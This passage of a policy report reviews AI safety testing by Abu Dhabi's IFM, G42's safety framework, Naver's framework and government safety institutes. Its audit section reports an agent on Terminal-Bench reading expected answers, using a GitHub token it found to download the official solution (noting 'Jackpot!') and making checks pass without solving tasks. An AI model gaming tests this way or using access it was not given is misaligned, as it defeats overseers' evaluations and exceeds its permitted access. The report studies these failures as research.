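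However, the warning came about two months after the model became available for anyone to download. It is also easy to miss, because the download page for the compressed version doesn't warn about unattended use. The page lists 18 capability scores and agent performance as the first highlight, but no safety results.

### The reward-hacking audit

A model can pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives an agent a command line and a job, such as recovering a damaged database, and then a program checks the result. K2-Horizon attempted each of the 89 tasks eight times and passed 500 of the 712 attempts, or 70.2 percent. The K2 Team then looked for reward hacking among those passes.

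The procedure came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For each pass, the judge read the agent's full record together with the task, the reference solution and the checking program's output. It had to decide whether the agent had solved the task by its own reasoning or had exploited something in its surroundings. It flagged 24 passes, on ten of the tasks:

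- In 8, the agent read the expected answer in the files that set up the task.
- In 5, it copied the fix from the public code of the project on which the task was based.
- In 5, it used correct answers visible in the supplied files to build or check its solution.
- In 4, it downloaded the benchmark's own solution.
- In 2, it made the checks succeed without solving the task.

If these passes count as failures, 476 passes remain and the score falls from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. That is still above the 65.2 percent scored by MiniMax M3, the next-best open-weight model in the comparison, whose score the team did not reduce.

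In one flagged attempt, the agent accidentally destroyed the log it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used the site to find the task and download its official solution. It wrote "Jackpot!" in its notes. The word appears in four of the 500 passes, and the judge flagged all four.

This audit is the closest thing to alignment research in the K2 reports. It tests whether the model does what its developers intend or merely produces the result that earns a pass. But it covers only one benchmark and only passing attempts, so it would miss an agent that cheated and still failed. The agent in the "Jackpot!" case also described its shortcut openly. An agent that hid its cheating would be harder to catch, although the judge could still see its commands.

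*K2-Horizon* describes a mistake that may explain why the model hunts for tokens and looks up answers, though the team doesn't make the connection. IFM trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Staff had put a GitHub token on the practice machines so that agents could make more requests to the site. By mistake, the token also gave access to IFM's private code, where agents could find solutions to their tasks. If some attempts that used those solutions earned high scores, training may have taught the model the habit. IFM released copies of the model from every stage of training, so anyone could test this by auditing copies from before and after reinforcement learning.

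### Dangerous capabilities and hidden goals

None of the K2 tests is a dangerous-capability evaluation. *K2-Horizon* explicitly excludes from its tests help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as deception and persuasion. The cyberattack prompts measure whether the model refuses, and some of the agent tasks show whether it can carry out an attack that it doesn't refuse, but no test measures how much it would add to an attacker's own abilities. Nor does any test check for hidden goals by comparing the model's behavior when it appears to be under observation with its behavior otherwise.

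K2-Horizon is probably less dangerous than the best models. It scored 32.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 41.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The lower score is a reason to expect that it would be less help to someone making a weapon, but only an evaluation of that risk could show how much less.

This gap matters more because K2-Horizon is open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing. People have already done this to thousands of text models. Enough retraining will remove any model's safeguards, so developers can only make the process more laborious. A high refusal score therefore describes K2-Horizon as IFM released it, and may not hold after an attacker retrains it. The earliest copies IFM released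 also probably predate most of the model's safety training, so an attacker who started from one would have less to undo.

The developer of an open model can't undo a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. IFM can't undo the release of any K2 model, so it has more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to finish its tests before a release.

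Casper and colleagues describe testing model copies that have been retrained to cause harm as one of the field's unsolved problems. The paper's 22 authors include staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and several North American universities, but none lists an institution in the Gulf or Asia.

IFM's openness does benefit safety, because IFM also publishes its training data. One promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. In some experiments that Casper and colleagues review, this greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons, but in another, on gpt-oss, it didn't work. An outside team could search IFM's data for such material, train one of the smaller K2 models without it, and compare that model with the original.

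### Where the tests came from

Libra-Eval, the software that runs the chat tests, seems to have been developed locally. *K2-Horizon* credits it to "Li et al.", and a researcher named Haonan Li is a core contributor to all three K2 models. One of its tasks is named after LibrAI, which the MBZUAI researcher Timothy Baldwin also lists as an affiliation. These links don't prove who wrote the software. The Do-Not-Answer dataset certainly came from MBZUAI, but researchers abroad wrote most of the others, including AgentHarm, which Britain's institute worked on and which supplies some of the agent tasks.

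| Test | Who wrote the tasks | Who built the method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Mostly researchers abroad, some at MBZUAI | Libra-Eval's authors, apparently with links to MBZUAI | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| UAE | Apparently IFM | Apparently IFM | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Agent | Researchers abroad, adapted by IFM | IFM, using existing agent software | GPT-4o, and people for the multi-round tasks |
| Reward hacking | Terminal-Bench's authors | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol |

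The table shows who chose the problem and who made the method, the first two of the five questions about capacity. For the UAE tests, the problem and the method both seem to be local. For the chat and agent tests, foreign researchers had already chosen most of the problems.

IFM ran all the tests itself, so the answer to the third question is clearly local. The testers don't seem to form a separate safety group. The report's list of core contributors has 20 people under evaluation and no heading for safety. Haonan Li is listed under evaluation, training data and training software. This arrangement makes it easier to use test results when building the next model, but it also means some people test their own work.

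There is less evidence on the fourth question, about who can act on a result. IFM can change its next model in response to a result, and it may have done so. The K2-V2 report called for better judgement about harmless requests, and K2-Horizon handled them much better. But the K2-Horizon safety evaluation ends with advice to users and sets no minimum score for release.

The fifth question is whether the work would continue if the foreign partner left. That partner is mainly OpenAI, which supplied every automated judge in the table. IFM could replace OpenAI fairly easily, because it already uses GLM-5.2 to judge some capability tests, and in training it uses the open-weight version of OpenAI's technology, which OpenAI can't take back. The scores would shift, though, and IFM would have to retest its older models to compare them fairly with newer ones.

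New test material would be harder to replace. K2-Horizon already scores perfectly on Do-Not-Answer and on AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, so neither can measure further improvement. If foreign researchers stopped publishing new attacks, IFM would have to write far more of its own. Laboratories in California would have a similar problem, since they use many of the same public datasets.

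IFM went from testing on 23 datasets to running its own UAE tests and a combined agent test in 14 months. Cohen and Levinthal expect latecomers to struggle, but IFM's university, MBZUAI, had been publishing on content safety since 2023, before IFM existed, so this case fits their theory quite well. IFM learned fastest where MBZUAI already had expertise, and it left out tests for dangerous capabilities, where there is no sign that MBZUAI had expertise.

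### What K2-Horizon may have learned from Chinese models

In the final stage of training, which used 330 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the largest K2-Horizon model learned by imitating examples of reasoning and agent work. *K2-Horizon* states that the team generated these examples mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so the model was trained on output from two of the other models in the safety comparison.

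A model can learn behaviors as well as skills from such examples. Earlier versions of K2-Horizon often sent repeated interrupt commands when a command line stopped responding. In the new examples, the agent waited in about 70 percent of these situations. After training on these examples, K2-Horizon almost always waited.

IFM's model could also have learned odd habits from its training examples. In one batch, 9.2 percent of the examples mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody had asked for, a quirk of the two Chinese models. Many of the models that IFM used also called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. IFM wrote filters to remove such examples and those with formatting errors or endless loops. None of the filters the team describes checks whether the agent behaved safely. For most of this stage, the team also kept examples in which the agent had failed at its task.

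K2-Horizon may therefore have inherited some of its teachers' behavior on malicious tasks. Its overall result as an agent, 58.3 percent, is almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 58.7. But two models can get the same percentage while failing different tasks, and on the UAE questions K2-Horizon behaved quite differently from both teachers. Those questions wouldn't reveal inherited attitudes on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan.

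The team could settle much of this with tests it already has. It could check whether K2-Horizon fails on the same tasks as its teachers more often than GLM-5.2 does, and run the agent test on the copy of the model from just before this stage. If failures increased after the stage, mostly on tasks where the teachers also fail, the model likely inherited them from its teachers.

Even the public safety examples that IFM prepared for training came from two datasets by the American chipmaker NVIDIA. There were 175,491 of them, about 1 percent of the 16.6 million public examples IFM processed. For the reinforcement learning, IFM trained five specialist versions of the largest model, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged them. None specialized in safety, which may be part of the reason K2-Horizon refuses well in conversation but poorly when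 it acts. A hub that trains on foreign models' output can end up with safety behavior that nobody in the hub chose.

### A comparison with South Korea

The K2 results come from one university institute and can't be generalized to the whole Gulf. Falcon comes from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and ALLaM from the Saudi company HUMAIN, and neither developer has a university's reasons to publish unfavorable results. Falcon's parameters are public, so IFM or anyone else could run the K2 tests on it and compare the two Abu Dhabi developers.

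The South Korean telephone operator SK Telecom built A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, from scratch as part of a government project to reduce reliance on foreign AI. The model came out in August 2026, and its parameters are public. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety test with 224 attack prompts. SK Telecom's own annotators wrote some of them in Korean, and the company collected others at an internal red-teaming event. Of the 224 prompts, 78 percent are conversations that build towards the harmful request over several messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each attack had succeeded.

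Users can run A.X K2 with or without extended reasoning, and SK Telecom tested both settings.

| Successful attacks (lower is safer) | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1, its predecessor | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

About 27 attacks on A.X K2 succeeded without extended reasoning, and about 76 succeeded with it. The higher figure matters more because SK Telecom used extended reasoning for the main capability scores it uses to promote the model. More than half of the malicious-use attacks succeeded in that setting. But extended reasoning made little difference to Qwen3.5 and made GLM-5.1 considerably safer.

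The comparison with the Chinese models may make A.X K2 look safer than it is. SK Telecom also trained it to resist red-teaming prompts, and if the same people wrote the training and test prompts, the model would already have been trained against their style of attack. The scoring rules also count a response as safe if it fails the judge's check for following instructions.

SK Telecom did more of its safety training itself than IFM seems to have done. It divided requests into 50 combinations of subject and task, wrote safety rules for them, and generated English and Korean examples following those rules. Its main training set includes 79,247 safety examples, about 1 percent of the total, which is similar to the share in IFM's public data. It also added safety to the later stages of reinforcement learning. The large improvement over A.X K1 suggests that the training worked, at least when the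 model does not use extended reasoning.

SK Telecom's test, like IFM's chat test, measures what the model will say but not what an attacker could make it do by retraining it. Both developers used an OpenAI model to judge the responses. South Korea trains its models with mostly home-grown staff, so this reliance on OpenAI probably has little to do with hiring from abroad.

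## Company safety policies and who helped to write them

IFM tested K2-Horizon's safety at length but set no minimum score for its release. A frontier safety framework should fill that gap by committing a company in advance to safeguards and to conditions for stopping work. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, published such a framework in February 2025 with help from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, a French organisation that specialises in risk management.

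### What companies promised in Seoul

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) credits METR with a "crucial role" in popularizing them. The earliest came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, an American start-up.

Governments then took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the UAE, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Mistral from France among the companies. Four more companies joined later.

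Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models within them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried out these commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

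The commitments are voluntary and cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with less advanced models could argue that they don't apply to it yet. They also treat outside help as normal, since they call for companies to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models.

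### How G42's framework works

G42's framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, requires staff to find out whether a new model is approaching either of two thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or could help design a new weapon with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that might cause critical damage.

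G42's publicity slightly overstates its policy. Its press release lists "autonomous decision-making risks" among those with clear thresholds (G42, 2025), but its summary page describes autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible future additions.

Testing starts with benchmarks that are easy to run, some public and some G42's own. If these can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 promises a deeper study in which testers retrain the model, give it tools and try to overcome its refusals. They may also test it in Arabic or Hindi if G42 built it for those languages. As described, this is the kind of dangerous-capability evaluation that IFM left out of its K2 tests.

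The results determine which safeguards the model needs. G42 has four levels of safeguards against misuse of a product and four against theft of the model.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; open release is possible |
| 2 | A determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups is highly unlikely |
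| 3 | The product resists sophisticated jailbreaks | The model resists concerted attempts at theft with state support |
| 4 | The product resists concerted attempts at misuse with state support | The model resists concerted attempts at theft with state support |

It is hard to tell what the highest of G42's levels of protection against theft would add to the one below it. The company's summary page lists encryption and shared control of access for level 3, but only "maximum security measures" for level 4.

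If G42 can't reach the required level of protection against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment, which could mean selling the model to fewer customers. If it can't protect the model from theft, it must pause further work on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's first policy was stricter about deployment. According to an earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or below after safeguards.

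G42's rule that it will openly release only level 1 models (first row of the table) may matter most in practice for Abu Dhabi. To follow it, G42 would need good evidence that a model had minimal dangerous abilities before letting anyone download it.

### Who oversees it

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board reviews the company's most capable models, investigates breaches and proposes changes to the framework. The company's executive committee must approve those changes. At its launch, the board had four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

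Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, led the board. He was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that built the Arabic model Jais with MBZUAI. He therefore had the authority to stop a release but also a commercial reason to allow it.

G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up the board and basic security and define dangerous capabilities. It would expand red-teaming and monitoring over the next six months, and after a year it would move to continuous improvement and more work with outsiders. It also promised a transparency report and an outside review every year.

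### What METR's templates supply

Companies can now use a template to write a safety framework. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers behind the frontier, and has blanks for the names of the committee and the auditor and for the benchmark scores that would trigger more thorough testing. METR later published a template for frontier developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, in English, French and Chinese, and put it in the public domain so that anyone may copy it.

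One of G42's clauses closely resembles a passage in the template for developers behind the frontier. METR suggests that a developer can sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by "comparing its general capabilities to those of another model" that someone has already evaluated. G42 will presume that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside organisation's model that is definitively below that threshold.

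G42's version is better in one respect, because it compares the models on benchmarks relevant to the danger instead of on general ability. But it turns an argument that a developer might sometimes make into an automatic presumption. In METR's template, the developer's report also goes to a committee and an outside organisation, which decide together what the evidence rules out, but G42's clause has no such step.

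The UAE's nuclear regulator used South Korean reviews as a similar shortcut at Barakah, but only where it had checked that the designs matched. Two AI models with similar benchmark scores, by contrast, may have learned from different data and have different weaknesses. The shortcut also becomes less useful as it gets harder to rule out biological risk in leading models, because G42 would then have to compare its models with older or weaker ones.

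G42's clause on outside reviews also differs from METR's template, which has an outside organisation audit the company's compliance every year. The clause provides for a review of whether G42's framework is adequate, so a reviewer could approve the framework without checking whether the company had followed it. G42's press release nonetheless describes the annual reviews as a check on compliance.

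None of this proves that G42 copied the template. METR's template is undated but cites an article from December 2024, so it may be only slightly older than G42's framework. METR also advised G42 directly, which could equally explain the resemblance. The idea isn't limited to latecomers either. In August 2025, METR (2025) updated its template for frontier developers, which draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. That template includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

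### How outsiders rate the framework

G42's framework looks strong compared with those of much larger companies. METR lists nine common elements of such policies, including capability thresholds, security and conditions for halting development. G42 is one of six companies whose policies have all nine, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24 percent, behind Anthropic with 34 percent and OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent.

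Both assessments come from organisations that helped G42. Stelling and most of the team worked at SaferAI, and they disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework. The criteria also come from earlier work by a group that included SaferAI's Siméon Campos. The scores may still be right, and the team published its reasons for each one. But a company that had help from its assessor should score well, so third place is better evidence of the advice G42 received than of its ability to test a model.

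In the detailed scores, G42 did best on having a risk committee of managers and on involving outside auditors, with 90 percent for each. It scored only 25 percent for describing its danger thresholds clearly, half the score of Anthropic or OpenAI, and zero for having outsiders repeat its tests. Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does.

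### Whether G42 has put the framework to use

A test result would be the best evidence that G42 uses its safety framework. When it published the framework, G42 also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that uses test software from Inception to measure the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If the tests are good, the leaderboard could give Abu Dhabi its own means of evaluating dangerous capabilities, which would matter more than the framework's written commitments.

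To apply the framework, though, the board needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold, which a ranking doesn't show. G42 defines its thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which score on a biology test means a beginner could use the model to make a weapon. The leaderboard also covers chemistry, for which the framework has no threshold.

G42's timetable put the start of the final phase in February 2026, so at least one transparency report and one outside review should exist by now. G42's launch documents predate those deadlines, and the assessments by METR and SaferAI covered only the written policy. It is therefore unclear whether G42 kept these promises or measured any of its models against the thresholds, and for now the framework is evidence only of what G42 intends to do.

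Other companies' records are a reason not to assume that G42 has kept every promise. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models from theft. Such protection makes up half of G42's system of levels. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although it had promised to share such results.

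A useful transparency report would name the models G42 tested, give their scores and explain how hard testers tried to get around the models' refusals. A report that only listed meetings and training sessions would fit the pattern of isomorphic mimicry.

It is also unclear how far the framework extends to MBZUAI. The framework's testing clauses refer to "G42" models and "our models". Jais probably qualifies, since Inception helped to build it. K2-Horizon comes from the university's own institute, IFM, which those clauses would not oblige to follow G42's rules. If G42 did apply its rules to K2-Horizon, the model's open release would have required evidence about biological and cyber risks that IFM's published tests don't provide. G42 and MBZUAI could remove the doubt by stating which policy governs each jointly built model.

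### Naver's different approach

Naver, the South Korean internet company, also met its promise to publish, but its framework follows METR's model much less closely. It contains five of METR's nine elements. It has no capability thresholds in METR's sense, no provisions to protect models from theft, no conditions for halting development and no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

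Naver's framework covers loss of control, the risk that people might become unable to direct or stop an AI system. G42 leaves this risk for later. Naver aims to evaluate its systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, using computing power as a rough guide to performance. A working group decides which risks to send to the company's board or its risk committee, which has the final say.

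| Score from Stelling and colleagues | G42 | Naver |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24% | 10% |
| Frequency of tests | 50% | 90% |
| Risk committee of managers | 90% | 0% |
| Risk committee of the board of directors | 0% | 90% |
| Involvement of outside auditors | 90% | 10% |

Naver's total score is low partly because it wrote down so little. Still, an outsider can easily check whether a test takes place every quarter, and directors have less reason than the head of a model-building company to approve a release without proper scrutiny. The comparison suggests that following the international form closely improves a company's score more reliably than it improves its decisions.

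Samsung, the other Korean signatory, also published a document. In March 2025, METR (2025) called Samsung's and IBM's publications "similar documents" but did not count them as frameworks.

### TII and Mistral

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, Stelling and colleagues listed TII and Mistral among six signatories that had not published a framework. The others were the American company Inflection AI and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

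TII and G42 are both in Abu Dhabi and signed the same text, so national policy alone can't explain the difference between them. One plausible reason is that G42 has more foreigners to reassure. It needs American chips, and its press release lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners. TII is a research institute with less need to win over foreign suppliers. It may also regard its Falcon models as too far from the frontier for the commitments to apply, although METR's template is meant for developers in that position.

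Mistral's silence is harder to interpret, because European law now covers some of what a company safety policy would. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly a danger of large-scale harm. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. They must define measurable levels of risk, fully assess a model before putting it on the market, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

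These duties apply to Mistral if any of its models falls into the systemic-risk class. The Code requires a company to supply its framework to the AI Office, but this doesn't make the framework public, so Mistral could have a detailed policy that only regulators can read. TII faces no comparable pressure at home, where the UAE's charter on AI is non-binding.

### Dependence or ordinary learning

The case for calling G42 dependent is fairly strong. The form of its policy came from abroad, and foreign organisations helped to write it and later graded it. Outsiders may also have influenced which dangers it covers. Cabral reports in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation risks* that G42's internal risk analysis drew on external AI safety experts. Whenever G42 relies on the presumption about weaker models, it also needs a foreign developer or evaluator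 to have tested the stronger model properly.

Companies with far more experience also use outside help. xAI worked with SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, on the questions it uses to test for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its procedures. The Seoul commitments encourage outside involvement, and a company writing its first policy has good reason to consult people who know the existing ones. G42 also adapted what it received, adding Arabic and Hindi testing and building a test platform at Inception.

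In writing its policy, G42 seems to have learned from METR and SaferAI rather than become dependent on them. METR can't take its templates back, and G42 could revise the policy without either organization. Dependence is more likely in testing because, as with the lasers Collins studied, written advice can't replace months of running difficult evaluations with people who know how.

Under the framework, if a G42 model reaches a threshold, the company must define a more advanced threshold and match it with stronger safeguards. METR and SaferAI could help with the wording again, but G42's own staff would first have to test the model well enough to detect that it had reached the existing threshold.

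## Government institutes, their mandates and their staff

Under G42's framework, G42's own staff make the hardest judgement, which is whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A government institute could make that judgement independently if it employed people who can run the tests. Britain is the best evidence that a government can hire such people quickly. Its science ministry had one researcher with frontier AI experience in June 2023, and three years later its AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff.

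### How Britain hired its testers

The one researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That summer the government set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Within 11 weeks, its researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Later that year, Hogarth wrote in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the total was 150 years.

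Adding up years is a crude measure because it doesn't show what anybody worked on. The researchers' previous employers are more informative. They included DeepMind, Microsoft and three American AI safety organisations, so some of the recruits had probably done safety research before. Collins's study of laser builders would support hiring such people.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It took on 23 more researchers over its first winter and began to test models before their release, according to its *Third progress report*. In May 2024 it published its first results, from tests of publicly available models the month before. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards, and even basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards. By then it had more than 30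 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), up from one just under a year earlier.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplements civil service pay with a "technical allowance". Its August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* gives a technical pay scale of £65,000 to £145,000. The top of the scale consists of a £74,605 basic salary and a £70,395 allowance. That is still modest for the field. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty".

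The top salary at Britain's AISI is worth about $195,000, less than half the $450,000 at the top of IFM's range for a data engineer in Abu Dhabi. A Gulf institute could easily pay more than AISI.

The AI Security Institute is cheap by AI standards. Its *About* page puts its funding at £66 million a year, almost nine times the roughly $10 million The New York Times reports for its American counterpart. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum salary, their pay would come to £14.5 million, or 22 percent of the budget. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which a small country would find harder to match than the budget.

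Like the Gulf's model builders, the AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits from abroad. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, although non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Xander Davies, an American who leads a red team there, chose London over a technology job in San Francisco. Security vetting limits this recruitment, because the common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain.

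### What the institute produces

The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advert for a new head. The advert lists the institute's main outputs, including Inspect, a free software platform for running safety tests, which researchers elsewhere now use. The institute's Alignment Project has given more than £27 million to over 60 research teams around the world. The institute has also tested more than 30 advanced models and drew on those tests for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

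Reporters from The New York Times watched four experts from AISI's red team ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave a detailed recipe. IFM's chat test of K2-Horizon used fixed prompts and did not persist in this way. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

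The UK institute researches dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment, but leaves out part of content safety. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A hub that copied this mandate would leave out the subject on which Gulf researchers have done their best work.

### What Britain already had

DSIT started with one researcher, but many more already worked in Britain. Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director while keeping a post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who works on alignment, helped plan its research. Neither had to emigrate or leave academia. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so AISI can also hire people who know how a frontier laboratory works and already live nearby. In Abu Dhabi, almost every experienced safety researcher would have to come from another country.

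Britain's early start also helped. The institute's origins go back to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hogarth's team was recruiting before other governments had comparable institutes, and the leading companies had promised it deep access to their models before it had many people to use that access. A government that asks for such access in 2027 will be one of many. Access to unreleased models also helps with recruitment, since researchers can't get it at most universities.

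The intelligence services also contributed. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Singapore and the UAE have capable security services, so this advantage may be easier to reproduce than the research community.

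AISI's fast learning does not necessarily contradict Cohen and Levinthal's prediction that late starters learn slowly, because the country as a whole was not a late starter. Since AISI only tests models, it also avoids the slow step of getting a company's existing engineers to use what the newcomers know, and leaves that to the developers.

Britain still depends on foreign companies for some of this work. In October 2026, the finance ministry announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

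### A tester without powers

AISI can't stop developers from releasing an AI system. DSIT's founding paper describes it as "not a regulator", makes information-sharing voluntary and leaves release decisions to the developers. It also says AISI won't certify any system as safe. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is still "not seeking to mandate requirements".

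AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train the top models, according to The New York Times, and much of the institute's research stays private. Davies told the newspaper that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. But a developer that disagreed with AISI could release its model anyway.

In 2011, the UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, relied on contractors for half of its first major review but made the licensing decisions itself. A Gulf AI institute could copy that arrangement and have more formal power than AISI from its first day, although it would need enough expertise to know when to use that power.

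### Five other institutes

The institutes in the table have similar names, but their mandates and resources vary a good deal. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | India | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | May 2024 | November 2024 | February 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Legal basis | Official designation | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Government decision | Part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Government decision that created no new legal body |
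| Host | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Ministry of Electronics and IT, with partner institutions | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry |
| Staff | – | About 30 planned at launch | About 30 in 2025 | – | Drawn from four member bodies |
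| Budget | S$50 million for the whole centre | – | – | About ₹205 million for all the mission's safety work | – |
| Tests models itself | Yes | Yes | Some, but mostly writes guides and tools | Mainly through partners | Through its members |
| Can compel developers | No | No | No | No | No |

South Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis, because a statute provides for it. The statute also promotes and regulates the AI industry, and the science ministry enforces the rules. The institute's host is a state research organisation that has developed technology for Korean companies for decades. The institute can draw on the host's engineers, but the host's main purpose is to help the industry grow.

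Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency hosts the country's AI safety institute. The institute has concentrated on telling companies how to evaluate and red-team their own systems, which spreads basic skills widely but gives its staff less practice in testing the strongest models.

India's institute is a network: the ministry sets the research themes, and universities and other partners do the work. Safety accounts for about 0.2 percent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget of nearly ₹104 billion, and far more goes to computing power. India's universities could build expertise this way, but a network has no single team that could test a new model in two weeks.

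France's institute, INESIA, coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a metrology laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. These bodies already had relevant staff, so France gained some testing capacity with little new hiring. INESIA has written advice for evaluators with limited time and money. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) summarises this advice, which is that evaluators should first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something. New hubs could use this advice, since most will have far fewer than 100 testers.

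None of the five institutes can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, so differences in staff and practice matter more than legal status, at least for now.

### Singapore's university-hosted institute

Singapore has attracted a Gemini research team from Google DeepMind, and its government has had an AI safety institute, which serves as a public evaluator, since 22 May 2024. According to Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), the state's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), designated an existing centre as the institute.

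That centre opened in 2022 at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) to work on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing private details. Its S$50 million comes from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*. The grant began about 20 months before the centre took on AI safety and covers all the centre's research, so it can't be compared with AISI's £66 million a year.

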